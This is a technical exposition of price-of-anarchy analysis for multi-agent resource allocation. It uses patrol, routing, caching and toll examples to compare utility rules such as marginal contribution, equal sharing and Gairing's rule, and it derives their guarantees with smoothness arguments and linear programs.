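For the ten patrols with marginal contribution, the optimum is 2.0. If each patrol's regret is at most 0.01, average W is at least (2.0 − 0.1)/2 = 0.95, even if the patrols keep changing sites forever.

The bound also weakens gradually if agents only come near an equilibrium. If every agent earns at least 90% of what it could earn by switching, Roughgarden's formula for valid utility games guarantees 0.9/1.9 of the optimum, or about 47%. *Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints* (2022) notes that some valid utility games have no pure equilibrium. But every finite game has at least one mixed equilibrium, in which agents choose at random, and the bound covers those too.

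A guarantee this broad covers some strange behaviour. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* constructs smooth games, including valid utility games, in which agents' regret vanishes quickly even though in every round every agent plays an action that is worse than some alternative no matter what the others do. The learning algorithms in these examples are chosen adversarially. The smoothness bound on the loss still holds, but low regret is weak evidence that agents are behaving sensibly.

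### Two classic bounds for traffic

Routing results give a sense of scale. They concern costs, so lower ratios are better.

In non-atomic routing, there are so many drivers that no single one noticeably affects the traffic. Suppose one road always takes an hour, and another takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it and the average journey lasts an hour. If half the drivers took each road, the average would be ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾ of an hour. The equilibrium average is 4/3 times this, which equals the upper limit that Roughgarden and Tardos proved for affine delays.

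Atomic routing has finitely many drivers, each of whom adds noticeably to the delay. With affine delays, the worst ratio is 5/2, and three drivers and six roads are enough to reach it. Call the roads G₁, G₂, G₃, H₁, H₂ and H₃, and let the delay on each equal the number of drivers on it. Driver i can take a short route along Gᵢ and Hᵢ, or a long one along the next driver's G road and both other drivers' H roads.

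If everyone takes the short route, each road has one driver and each journey takes 2. If everyone takes the long route, each G road has one driver and each H road has two, so each journey takes 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. A driver who switched alone to the short route would be the second driver on a G road and the third on an H road, so the journey would still take 2 + 3 = 5. Nobody gains by switching alone, so the long routes are an equilibrium, with a journey time 5/2 times the lowest possible.

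The proof that nothing is worse is a smoothness argument. For costs, the inequality is

Σ Cᵢ(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · C(o) + μ · C(a), which gives a ratio of at most λ/(1 − μ).

Consider a road that y drivers use at the optimum and z use at the equilibrium. If the y drivers each switched to it alone, each would face a delay of at most z + 1. For any whole numbers y and z,

y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z²,

and y² and z² are the total delays on that road at the optimum and at the equilibrium. Adding up the roads gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so the ratio is at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2. The two sides of the inequality are equal when y = 1 and z is 1 or 2, and these are exactly the numbers of drivers on the G and H roads in the example.

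Smoothness arguments cannot prove every true bound on pure equilibria, because any bound they prove must also hold for correlated and random behaviour. Suppose four drivers each choose one of six parallel roads, and the delay on each road is again the number of drivers using it. In every pure equilibrium, the drivers use four different roads and each has a delay of 1, which is the minimum. In a mixed equilibrium where every driver picks a road uniformly at random, each driver meets an average of 3/6 others, so the expected delay is 1.5. On parallel roads with affine delays, the total delay in the worst pure equilibrium is 4/3 of the minimum. No smoothness argument can prove this bound, because the expected total delay in the mixed equilibrium is 3/2 of the minimum.

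Some games are not smooth for any useful λ and μ. In Roughgarden's example, each member of a network pays for links to others and incurs an infinite cost if the network is disconnected. Combining one member's links from the optimum with everyone else's links from an equilibrium may leave the network disconnected, which makes the left side of the inequality infinite.

### Where smoothness misjudges a utility

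For utility design, smoothness has a more basic flaw. Suppose a designer halves the utilities of all the patrols. Each patrol still ranks its actions the same way, so the equilibria are the same and marginal contribution still guarantees one half. But the smoothness bound falls from one half to one third. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* gives the bound as g/(1 + g) for agents that receive a fraction g of their marginal contribution, and halving the utilities changes g from 1 to ½.

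The loss comes from the first step of the chain, W(e) ≥ Σ Uᵢ(e), which discards any amount by which the utilities fall short of W. Budget-balanced utilities add up to exactly W, so smoothness always favours them. Paccagnan and colleagues proved that equal sharing has the best smoothness bound among all rules whose utilities add up to no more than W. For coverage problems, where a site counts once, that bound is one half. Yet they give another rule, with utilities that add up to less than W, whose true price of anarchy is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. A designer who compared the two rules by smoothness would wrongly choose equal sharing. In the thesis, Paccagnan calls the apparent advice to use budget-balanced utilities misleading.

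If the utilities add up to more than W, the first step of the chain fails and ordinary smoothness gives no bound. The cost version has the same two problems. Road tolls make drivers' costs add up to more than the total delay, which loosens the bound, and rebates make them add up to less, so the method no longer applies.

*When Smoothness is Not Enough* corrects this by putting the discarded difference back into the definition:

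Σ Uᵢ(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + [W(a) − Σ Uᵢ(a)] ≥ λ · W(o) − μ · W(a).

At an equilibrium, no agent gains by switching, so the left side is at most W(e). The bound λ/(1 + μ) follows, whatever the utilities add up to. For the patrols with halved utilities, λ = ½ and μ = 0 satisfy the new inequality, so the bound is again one half.

### From infinitely many problems to one linear program

With the corrected definition, the designer must still find the best λ and μ and show that no better bound exists. Paccagnan and colleagues solved both problems for the standard resource allocation model. Given w, f and the largest possible number of agents n, their method computes the exact price of anarchy. The class contains infinitely many problems, since it allows any number of resources and any lists of actions, but they reduce it to a small set of numbers in four steps.

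The worst case over all problems in the class is the same as the worst case over those with two actions per agent. Any problem can be reduced to this form by deleting every action except the one each agent takes in the worst equilibrium and the one it takes in the best joint action. The equilibrium is still an equilibrium, because agents have fewer ways to deviate, and the optimum is still available. The reduced problem is therefore at least as bad as the original, and it also belongs to the class.

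Multiplying all the resource values by the same number changes neither the equilibria nor the ratio, so we can scale the values to make the equilibrium worth 1. The worst problem is then the one with the most valuable optimum.

**Label the resources.** Each resource gets a label (a, x, b), where

- a is the number of agents that use it only at the equilibrium
- x is the number that use it in both allocations
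- b is the number that use it only at the optimum.

Here a is a count of agents, not a joint action. The resource has a + x users at the equilibrium and b + x at the optimum. All resources with the same label behave alike, so only their total value matters. We write θ(a, x, b) for this total.

In the two-patrol problem, patrol 1 uses site A only at the equilibrium and patrol 2 uses it only at the optimum, so A has the label (1, 0, 1). One patrol uses B, only at the optimum, so B has the label (0, 0, 1). One patrol uses C, only at the equilibrium, so C has the label (1, 0, 0). Before scaling, the totals for these three labels are 1, 0.9 and 0.1, respectively.

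Suppose each agent considers switching alone to its optimal action. At a resource labelled (a, x, b), each of the a agents that would leave gives up f(a + x), each of the b agents that would arrive receives f(a + x + 1), and the x agents that would stay see no change. At an equilibrium no agent gains by switching, so the total given up, summed over all agents, is at least the total received.

The result is a linear program, in which every quantity is a weighted sum of the unknowns θ. The program is to maximise

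Σ w(b + x) · θ(a, x, b)

subject to

The constraints are Σ [a · f(a + x) − b · f(a + x + 1)] · θ(a, x, b) ≥ 0, Σ w(a + x) · θ(a, x, b) = 1, and, for every label, θ(a, x, b) ≥ 0.

The sums run over all labels with 1 ≤ a + x + b ≤ n. The objective is the value of the optimum, and the price of anarchy is 1 divided by its maximum. (The designer must also make f(1) positive. Otherwise a lone agent could be content at a worthless site, and the price of anarchy would be 0.)

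The program's answer is exact, even though the single combined condition in the last of the four steps could hold when one agent wants to move, as long as the others would lose enough by moving. Paccagnan and colleagues showed this by building a symmetrical problem out of any solution to the program. They split each θ equally among n copies of a resource and arrange the copies in a ring. Agent 1 uses certain positions on the ring at the equilibrium and others at the optimum, agent 2 uses the same pattern shifted by one place, and so on. All the agents then face the same choice, so each one's gain from switching is 1/n of the total. If the total is not positive, no agent wants to move. Every solution to the program therefore corresponds to a real problem with a real equilibrium.

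### The dual program

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value but with the roles of unknowns and constraints exchanged. Here the dual has only two unknowns, t ≥ 0 and M. It is to minimise M subject to

w(b + x) + t · [a · f(a + x) − b · f(a + x + 1)] ≤ M · w(a + x)

for every label (a, x, b), with w(0) = 0 and f(n + 1) = 0.

Any t and M that satisfy these constraints guarantee that an equilibrium is worth at least 1/M of the optimum. The proof multiplies each constraint by θ(a, x, b) and adds them up. The first terms sum to the value of the optimum, the bracketed terms sum to a nonnegative number at an equilibrium, and the right side sums to M times the value of the equilibrium. The optimum is therefore worth at most M times the equilibrium, and the smallest M gives the best guarantee.

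The two unknowns, t = 1/λ and M = (1 + μ)/λ, are the parameters λ and μ of the corrected smoothness condition in another form. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* can therefore extend the exact result to mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, and so to agents that learn with low regret.

Both programs are small. With 100 agents, the first has 176,850 unknowns. The dual has two unknowns, and Paccagnan and colleagues showed that 20,001 constraints are enough, since only labels that contain a zero or satisfy a + x + b = n can matter. The size of both programs doesn't depend on the number of actions available to the agents, whereas earlier methods based on smoothness led to programs that grew exponentially with the numbers of agents and actions.

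### Three agents by hand

For a coverage problem with three agents, the dual is small enough to solve by hand. A site counts once no matter how many agents choose it, so w(1) = w(2) = w(3) = 1. Rescaling f does not change the equilibria, so let f(1) = 1. Suppose also that f is never negative and never increases as more agents choose the site.

The label (0, 0, 1) describes a site that nobody uses at the equilibrium and one agent uses at the optimum. Its constraint is 1 − t ≤ 0, so t must be at least 1. A larger t only tightens the constraints that determine M, so t = 1 is best. Three of the remaining labels can determine M, and their constraints imply those for the others.

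| Label | What happens at the site | Constraint | Marginal contribution | Equal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | One agent is there at the equilibrium, and a different one at the optimum | M ≥ 1 + f(1) − f(2) | 2 | 3/2 |
| (2, 0, 1) | Two agents are there at the equilibrium, and the third at the optimum | M ≥ 1 + 2f(2) − f(3) | 1 | 5/3 |
| (2, 1, 0) | All three are there at the equilibrium, and one of them stays at the optimum | M ≥ 1 + 2f(3) | 1 | 5/3 |

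The inverse of the price of anarchy is therefore

M = 1 + max{ f(1) − f(2), 2f(2) − f(3), 2f(3) }.

Marginal contribution has f = (1, 0, 0), so M = 2 and the guarantee is 1/2. Equal sharing has f = (1, 1/2, 1/3), so M = 5/3 and the guarantee is 3/5.

The constraints that set M also identify the worst problems. For marginal contribution, the critical label is (1, 0, 1), the label of site A in the two-patrol problem. One agent occupies a site that another agent should cover, which makes the site worthless to the other agent. For equal sharing, one critical label is (2, 1, 0), which describes the shared site in a small version of the ten-patrol problem. Suppose three patrols can reach a shared site worth 3, and each has a private site worth 1. With all three at the shared site, each receives 1 and has no reason to leave. W is then 3, while the best arrangement keeps one patrol there, sends the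 other two to their private sites, and is worth 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

The two rules therefore fail in opposite ways. Marginal contribution gives a second agent at a site no utility, so it never keeps agents crowded there. But it also gives an agent no reason to move to an occupied site and free the agent already there to go elsewhere. Equal sharing does give it a reason, but can attract too many agents. A rule that gives the second agent a share between 0 and 1/2 balances the two risks, and the same linear program can search for the best one.

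### More agents and less certain success

The advantage of equal sharing in this calculation depends on the number of agents and the objective. For coverage with n agents, equal sharing has a price of anarchy of 1/(2 − 1/n), which falls towards one half as n grows. With ten agents it is 10/19, or about 0.526, slightly below the ratio of 0.55 in the original patrol example.

For objectives with diminishing returns, Paccagnan and colleagues derived explicit formulas for both rules, so the designer does not even need to solve a linear program. Under marginal contribution, with w scaled so that w(1) = 1, the formula is

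M = 1 + max over j of min(j, n − j) · [2w(j) − w(j − 1) − w(j + 1)] / w(j).

The term in square brackets measures how sharply returns diminish at j agents. In vehicle-target assignment with success probability p, the maximum occurs at j = 1, and the formula gives a price of anarchy of 1/(1 + p) for any group of two or more agents. When p = 1, a second vehicle at a target is useless, and the price of anarchy is the familiar one half.

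The following values come from the formulas for the two rules.

| Objective | Agents | Marginal contribution | Equal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (p = 1) | 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Coverage (p = 1) | 10 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Vehicle-target, p = 0.5 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Vehicle-target, p = 0.5 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

With less certain vehicles, equal sharing has the better guarantee for three agents but the worse one for ten. A designer who tested only small teams could therefore pick the rule with the worse guarantee at full size. The calculation should use the largest number of agents the system might contain.

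These figures describe only the worst equilibrium, and whether agents reach it depends on how they adjust their actions. Two rules with similar figures in the table can still differ greatly in their price of stability.

### Rescaled and shifted utilities

Two papers from 2026 object that the price of anarchy depends on arbitrary choices of scale. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* argues this for shifts, which add the same constant to every cost. Suppose two agents each choose option A or B. If they choose the same option, each has a cost of 11. If the first chooses A and the second B, each has a cost of 10, and if the first chooses B and the second A, each has a cost of 1. Both outcomes in which they choose differently are equilibria, so the price of anarchy is 10. Adding 10 to every cost gives neither agent a reason to behave differently, but each agent's cost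 is now 20 at one equilibrium and 11 at the other, and the price of anarchy falls to about 1.8.

Replacing the 10 with a larger number makes the original ratio as large as one likes. The paper builds such examples from affine congestion costs, but the bound of 5/2 does not cover them because it assumes that each cost has the form cx + d with c and d both at least zero. For example, a machine that needs 1 second for one job and 2 more for each further job takes 2x − 1 seconds for x jobs. This cost is positive for one or more jobs, but d is −1. Engineers who fit cost curves to data can easily get negative coefficients, and would have to check the signs before relying on the 5/2 bound.

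Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, object to the way the usual ratio adds up different people's utilities. In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, utility has no natural unit, so one person's numbers still describe the same preferences after they are tripled. Suppose two people receive 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person receives 1 and the other 4. Each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so in equilibrium neither cooperates and the total is 4. The best total is 6, so the ratio of best to equilibrium is 3/2. If the first person's numbers are tripled, the equilibrium total becomes 6 + 2 = 8. The best outcome is now the one where only the second person cooperates, with a total of 12 + 1 = 13, so the ratio becomes 13/8.

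Shilov and colleagues propose multiplying utilities instead of adding them. The product, known as Nash welfare, is 9 when both cooperate and 4 at the equilibrium, a ratio of 9/4. Tripling one person's utilities triples both products, so the ratio stays the same. Adding a constant to one person's utilities does not change it either, because they measure each utility from a baseline in which the person gets nothing. Their version of smoothness replaces the sums with products, and it extends to coarse correlated equilibria under a slightly stronger condition. They apply it to games in which each agent picks one resource, and a resource's benefit to each user falls as its load grows. If the benefit falls no faster than the load to the power −d, the best Nash welfare is at most 2ᵈ times the equilibrium value.

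These objections matter most when W is the sum of the agents' own utilities, as it often is for drivers or firms. In utility design, W and the assigned utilities are separate functions, so the designer can multiply an agent's utility by a positive number or add a constant to it without changing the equilibria or W. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* points out that multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding a separate constant to each, leaves the exact price of anarchy unchanged but can change the ordinary smoothness bound.

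The ratio still depends on the zero point of W. Suppose the two patrols belong to a system that also has fixed cameras, whose sites are worth 10. Including this value in W raises the ratio from 1.1/1.9 = 0.58 to 11.1/11.9 = 0.93, although the patrols lose 0.8 in both cases. The standard model avoids this by counting only value that the agents produce, with w(0) = 0. A designer who uses another baseline should report the absolute loss alongside the ratio.

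Nash welfare, the product of the agents' utilities, would be a poor substitute for W here. Marginal contribution works by giving redundant agents a utility of zero, so a single redundant patrol would make the product zero, however well the sites were covered.

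## Choosing the utility with the best worst-case guarantee

For a given rule f, the dual program finds the price of anarchy by minimising M over two unknowns, M and t. A designer who wants the best rule must also treat f(1), …, f(n) as unknowns. The constraints then contain products of unknowns, such as t · f(2), so the problem is not a linear program in this form.

Paccagnan and colleagues avoid the products with a change of variables. Multiplying every f(j) by the same positive number does not change the equilibria, so the rule g(j) = t · f(j) is just as good as f. The program is now to minimise M subject to

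w(b + x) + a · g(a + x) − b · g(a + x + 1) ≤ M · w(a + x)

for every label (a, x, b). It has n + 1 unknowns, which are g(1), …, g(n) and M. The solution gives the best rule g and its price of anarchy, 1/M. With 100 agents, there are 101 unknowns and 20,001 constraints. If W has diminishing returns, the designer can consider only rules that never increase with j and never fall below marginal contribution, which cuts the number of constraints to 5,050. The designer solves the program once, before the system starts, and gives every agent the same list of n numbers.

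### The best rule for three agents

For coverage with three agents and f(1) = 1, the earlier calculation gave

M = 1 + max{ 1 − f(2), 2f(2) − f(3), 2f(3) }.

To find the smallest possible M, multiply the first term in the braces by 4 and the second by 2, and add the third:

4 · [1 − f(2)] + 2 · [2f(2) − f(3)] + 2f(3) = 4.

Everything that depends on f cancels. The weights 4, 2 and 1 add up to 7, so the weighted average of the three terms is 4/7 for every rule. The largest term cannot be below the average, so M is at least 1 + 4/7 = 11/7.

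A rule reaches this limit if all three terms equal 4/7. The third term then gives f(3) = 2/7, and the first gives f(2) = 3/7. With these values, the second term is 6/7 − 2/7 = 4/7, as required. The best rule is therefore f = (1, 3/7, 2/7), which guarantees 7/11 of the optimum, or about 0.636. Marginal contribution guarantees 0.5, and equal sharing guarantees 0.6.

### Any number of agents

Martin Gairing found the best rule for coverage with n agents in 2009. As in the case of three agents, all the terms that determine M are equal at the best rule. Calling their common value χ,

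j · f(j) − f(j + 1) = χ for j = 1, …, n − 1, and (n − 1) · f(n) = χ.

Starting from f(1) = 1, the first equation gives f(2) = 1 − χ, the next gives f(3) = 2 − 3χ, and so on. The last equation fixes χ. The result is

f(j) = (j − 1)! · [c + 1/j! + 1/(j + 1)! + … + 1/(n − 1)!] / D

where c = 1/[(n − 1) · (n − 1)!] and D = c + 1/1! + 1/2! + … + 1/(n − 1)!. (When j = n, only c remains in the square brackets.)

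The price of anarchy is D/(D + 1). As n grows, D approaches e − 1, so the guarantee approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. It converges quickly, falling from 0.667 with two agents to 0.636 with three and 0.633 with four.

The table compares the utility each agent receives at a site worth 1 under the three rules, for a system of up to ten agents.

| Agents at the site | Marginal contribution | Gairing's rule | Equal share |
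|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.418 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.254 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.139 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.100 |

A designer who cannot put a limit on the number of agents can use the limiting form of the rule,

f(j) = (j − 1)! · [1/j! + 1/(j + 1)! + …] / (e − 1),

which guarantees 1 − 1/e for a group of any size. Gairing considered only rules that never increase with j and never pay out more than a site is worth. Paccagnan and colleagues dropped both restrictions and found numerically that the best guarantee was still the same.

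### Rewarding an agent that adds nothing

A second patrol at a covered site adds nothing to W, yet Gairing's rule gives it more than 40% of the site's value. The earlier problem with two patrols shows why this helps. Under marginal contribution, patrol 1 can stay at site A and patrol 2 at site C, which leaves W at 1.1.

Under the three-agent rule, patrol 2 would receive 3/7 at A, more than the 0.1 it receives at C, so it moves to A and W falls to 1.0. Patrol 1 now also receives only 3/7 at A. It would have site B, worth 0.9, to itself, so it moves there and W rises to 1.9, the optimum. Because the rule rewards an agent for joining an occupied site, one agent can cause another to move to a site that only the other can reach.

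The rule achieves this by giving up alignment, since patrol 2 gains from a move that lowers W. The reward must therefore be large enough to make agents leave the worst arrangements without drawing too many of them to one site. Some poor equilibria remain, but the loss in each is limited. For example, if C were worth 0.5, patrol 2 would stay there and W would be 1.5, compared with an optimum of 1.9.

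A rule with a better guarantee can still do worse on a particular problem. In the example of ten patrols and eleven sites, Gairing's rule for ten agents gives each of seven patrols at the shared site 1.1 × 0.095, or about 0.104, slightly more than the 0.1 available at a private site. An eighth patrol would lower this to 0.09, so every equilibrium has seven patrols at the shared site, and W is 1.4, or 70% of the optimum. Equal sharing achieves 55% on this problem, and marginal contribution achieves 100%.

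### Tests on vehicles and data caches

Paccagnan and colleagues tested the rules on 100,000 random vehicle-target problems. Each problem had ten vehicles, eleven targets with random values between 0 and 1, and a success probability of 0.8. Each vehicle could choose between two randomly selected targets. The problems were small enough to find each problem's optimum and worst equilibrium by exhaustive search.

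| Rule | Guaranteed ratio | Worst ratio in 100,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.556 | 0.715 |
| Equal share | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Optimised by linear program | 0.688 | 0.802 |

All three rules did much better than their worst-case guarantees, partly because the vehicles had so few options. More usefully, the optimised rule also did better than the other two on ordinary problems, although the linear program is designed only to improve the worst case. For every ratio up to 0.95, fewer problems had that ratio or a lower one under the optimised rule than under either of the others.

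The second, larger test concerned mobile data networks, which can reduce peak traffic by storing popular songs and films close to the people who request them. The simulation placed 100 storage nodes and 1,000 items at random on an 800 by 800 grid. Each item was in demand within a distance of 200, and each node could store five of the items in demand at its location. The item ranked r in popularity had a request rate of 1/r^α, with α between 0.6 and 0.9. W was the total request rate of all items stored at least once, so this was a coverage problem.

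An earlier proposal for such networks had used equal sharing. Paccagnan and colleagues compared it with Gairing's rule on 100,000 random layouts, and Gairing's rule did better both on average and in the worst cases. With α = 0.7, the nodes took an average of 5.4 rounds to reach an equilibrium under Gairing's rule and 5.6 under equal sharing, and never more than 11. (In one round, every node revises its choice once.)

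The problem was too large for the researchers to find the true optimum, so they divided W by the total request rate of all 1,000 items. This understates how close both rules come to the optimum, because the nodes can hold only 500 items between them. With α = 0.7, the 500 most popular items account for about 79% of requests, so even a perfect arrangement could not score higher than that.

### How much better a central algorithm could do

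For coverage with many agents, Gairing's rule reaches Feige's limit for central algorithms, so using local utilities does not worsen the worst-case guarantee, provided that the agents reach an equilibrium quickly. The guarantee of 7/11 for three agents is slightly higher than Feige's limit but does not contradict it, because the limit applies when the number of agents can grow. With only three agents, a computer can check every joint action.

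Barman, Fawzi and Fermé (2020), in *Tight Approximation Guarantees for Concave Coverage Problems*, found the corresponding limit for other objectives with diminishing returns. Their central algorithm first solves an easier problem in which the planner can divide an agent among several actions, and then rounds the solution to whole choices. If the easier problem puts x agents at a resource, the analysis treats the number there after rounding as a random number with mean x. In the least favourable case, this number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent rare events. The algorithm therefore guarantees the fraction

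α = min over x of E[w(Poisson(x))] / w(x), for x = 1, 2, 3, …

Barman and colleagues proved that doing better is NP-hard whenever w(j)/j tends to zero as j grows. For vehicle-target assignment, the limit is (1 − e⁻ᵖ)/p. With p = 0.8, this is 0.688, which matches the optimised rule's guarantee for ten vehicles to three decimal places.

Barman and colleagues computed the best price of anarchy for 20 agents and found that, for some values of p, it is lower than the limit for central algorithms. With p = 0.5, for example, the limit is 0.787, while the linear program gives about 0.777 for large teams. A designer who needs the extra percentage point may therefore prefer a central algorithm, if one computer can collect the information in time.

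Local utilities can also have a better guarantee than a simple central algorithm. Suppose that a resource's value grows with each of the first ℓ agents and then stops growing, so that w(j) = min(j, ℓ). The limit is then

1 − ℓ^ℓ · e^(−ℓ) / ℓ!

which is 0.632 for ℓ = 1, 0.729 for ℓ = 2 and 0.825 for ℓ = 5. According to *Accelerated Relax-and-Round for Concave Coverage Problems* (2026), the limit rises because the problem becomes more continuous and so easier to compute. Barman and colleagues report that the best local utilities reach this limit for every ℓ, whereas the greedy algorithm guarantees only 0.632.

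### Increasing returns

The choice of f helps much less when agents produce more together than separately. Suppose w(j) = j², so ten agents at one resource produce 100 times as much as one agent alone. Each of ten agents can choose a private site worth 1 or a shared site worth 1. W is 10 if they all choose their private sites and 100 if they all choose the shared site.

An agent that moves alone to the shared site receives f(1), the same as at its private site. It gains nothing by moving, whatever f the designer chooses, so having all ten agents at their private sites is always an equilibrium. No rule can therefore guarantee more than 10/100 = 0.1. By the same argument, with n agents and w(1) = 1, the guarantee is at most n/w(n).

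Paccagnan and colleagues proved that equal sharing achieves this limit for every objective with increasing returns. So does any other rule with f(1) = 1 and every f(j) between 1 and w(j)/j. Marginal contribution exceeds that range, and its guarantee with ten agents and w(j) = j² is only about 0.053.

Rules with the same guarantee can behave differently. Under equal sharing, f(j) = j, so if one agent happens to move to the shared site, a second would receive 2 there instead of 1 at its private site. The others then gain by following, and W rises to 100. Under the constant rule f(j) = 1, nobody gains by following. But equal sharing doesn't help if the private sites are worth, say, 1.01, because the first agent would then lose by moving.

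A central planner would easily find the best arrangement in this example. But Paccagnan and colleagues do not establish what a polynomial-time algorithm could guarantee for increasing returns in general, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from decentralisation. A designer with such an objective should look for a way to move several agents at once, because adjusting f cannot solve the problem.

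### Worst and best equilibria

Improving the guarantee for the worst equilibrium can make the best equilibrium worse. With the three-agent rule f = (1, 3/7, 2/7), suppose each of three patrols can choose either a shared site worth 7 or its own private site worth slightly less than 2. A patrol receives at least 7 × 2/7 = 2 at the shared site, so all three go there and W is 7. This is the only equilibrium. The best arrangement sends one patrol to the shared site and the other two to their private sites, for a total of almost 7 + 2 + 2 = 11. The price of stability is therefore no higher than the price of anarchy, 7/11.

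Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, worked out this trade-off for coverage problems in which each agent chooses one resource and f never increases with j. The price of stability is

min over j of 1 / [1 + (j − 1) · f(j)].

The price of stability equals 1 only under the marginal contribution rule, where every agent after the first receives nothing. The price of anarchy is then 1/2. At the other extreme, a rule that guarantees 1 − 1/e for the worst equilibrium of a large group can guarantee no more than 1 − 1/e for the best equilibrium.

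The formulas of Ramaswamy and colleagues also allow compromises between these extremes. The table gives the guarantees for ten agents.

| Rule f | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution: 1, 0, 0, … | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1, 0.333, 0, 0, … | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0.387, 0.161, 0, … | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Gairing's rule: 1, 0.418, 0.254, 0.180, … | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Equal share: 1, 0.5, 0.333, 0.25, … | 0.53 | 0.53 |

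The last small improvement in the worst-case guarantee, from 0.62 to 0.63, lowers the guarantee for the best equilibrium from 0.72 to 0.63. Equal sharing is a poor choice by either measure.

The second rule in the table, which rewards only one extra agent at a site, does well on both earlier examples. In the two-patrol problem, the reward is enough to move patrol 2 to site A, so the patrols reach the optimum. In the ten-patrol problem, a third patrol at the shared site would receive nothing, so exactly two stay there and W is 1.9 out of 2.0.

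More information can remove the trade-off. Ramaswamy and colleagues let each agent switch between marginal contribution and Gairing's rule by comparing two values:

- the most valuable resource on the agent's own list that no other agent covers
- the most valuable uncovered resource on its own list or on the lists of agents linked to it.

A second agent is linked to the first if it occupies a resource on the first agent's list. Any agent that occupies a resource on a linked agent's list is also linked to the first.

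If the first value is at least as high as the second, the agent uses marginal contribution. Otherwise, a linked agent could cover something more valuable, so the agent uses Gairing's rule, which gives it a reason to join a site that another agent already covers and prompt that agent to move. In the two-patrol problem, patrol 2 at C learns that patrol 1 could reach B, so it uses Gairing's rule and moves to A. Patrol 1 then has the best uncovered site on its own list, so it uses marginal contribution and moves to B.

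With this combination, the price of anarchy is as high as under Gairing's rule and the price of stability is 1. Giving every agent W itself would not achieve this, because the price of anarchy would then be only 1/2. However, the combination requires agents to pass on information about resources they cannot reach themselves.

### Tolls as a design problem

The same method applies when W is a cost. In atomic routing, a driver on a road with x users suffers a delay ℓ(x). If the designer adds a toll τ(x), the driver chooses a route as if the delay were

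f(x) = ℓ(x) + τ(x),

while the designer still measures the system by total delay. Choosing the toll is therefore the same as choosing f. If the drivers are people, the calculation assumes that they all weigh money against time in the same way.

In *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) found the best tolls with a linear program like the one for utilities. They concentrated on local tolls, which depend only on a road's own delay function and, in most versions, on how many drivers use it. Unlike global tolls, which can also depend on the rest of the network and every driver's destination, local tolls do not have to change when a road opens or a driver picks a new destination.

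The table gives the price of anarchy for delays that are polynomials with nonnegative coefficients. Lower is better.

| Highest power of x in the delay | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best constant local toll | Best local toll | Global toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.012 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.101 | 5 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 18.36 | 15.551 | 15 |
| 4 | 267.64 | 391.00 | 89.41 | 55.452 | 52 |

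A marginal-cost toll charges drivers for the delay they cause others. In non-atomic routing, the toll makes every equilibrium optimal. With finitely many drivers, it still makes the best arrangement an equilibrium, but the worst equilibrium with the toll can be worse than the worst equilibrium without one.

The earlier example of three drivers and six roads shows this if we add roads K₁, K₂ and K₃, which the drivers use in the same way as the H roads. The delay on each road is the number of drivers using it, x, so the marginal-cost toll is x − 1. The short route takes 3 when all three drivers use it. On the long route, each driver travels alone on one G road, then uses two H roads and two K roads, each of which they share with one other driver, so the journey takes 1 + 4 × 2 = 9.

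With tolls, the long route costs each driver 1 + 4 × 3 = 13. A driver who switched alone to the short route would be the second driver on a G road and the third on two others, at a cost of 3 + 5 + 5 = 13. As with marginal contribution, no driver gains by switching first, so the drivers can stay on routes that take three times as long as necessary. Without tolls, switching would cut a driver's journey from 9 to 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, so the bad arrangement would not be an equilibrium.

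The optimal tolls combine linearly. If a road's delay is 3x + 5, the designer can compute the best toll for a delay of x and the best toll for a constant delay of 1, then add three times the first to five times the second. A short list of precomputed tolls therefore covers every polynomial delay up to a given degree. Some optimal tolls may be negative, but the designer can rescale f to make them all nonnegative without changing the price of anarchy.

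Paccagnan and Gairing (*In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, 2021) proved that, unless P = NP, even a planner who controls every driver cannot guarantee lower ratios in polynomial time than those in the last column of the table. The limits 2, 5, 15 and 52 are Bell numbers, which count the ways to divide 2, 3, 4 and 5 objects into groups. Paccagnan and Gairing's global taxes come arbitrarily close to the limit for polynomial delay functions and for a much wider class.

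These guarantees also cover agents that learn with low regret. Paccagnan and Gairing use this to turn the design into a central algorithm. A computer sets the taxes, simulates drivers who learn to avoid them, and keeps the best joint action that appears. This algorithm has the best worst-case guarantee possible in polynomial time.

The figures in the table are too high for roads that congestion slows only slightly. If the delay is αx + β and α/(α + β) is at most q on every road, the limit is 1 + q instead of 2. For example, if every road takes ten minutes when empty and one more minute for each driver, then q = 1/11, and the best taxes keep total delay within about 9% of the minimum.

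### Guarantees by type of objective

The table summarizes the main choices. The utility rules, including the switching rule, assume that each agent can count the other agents at every resource it could choose.

| Objective | Rule | Guarantee | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Marginal contribution | 0.50, and the optimum is an equilibrium | Local counts |
| Coverage, any number of agents | Gairing's rule | 0.632 | Local counts |
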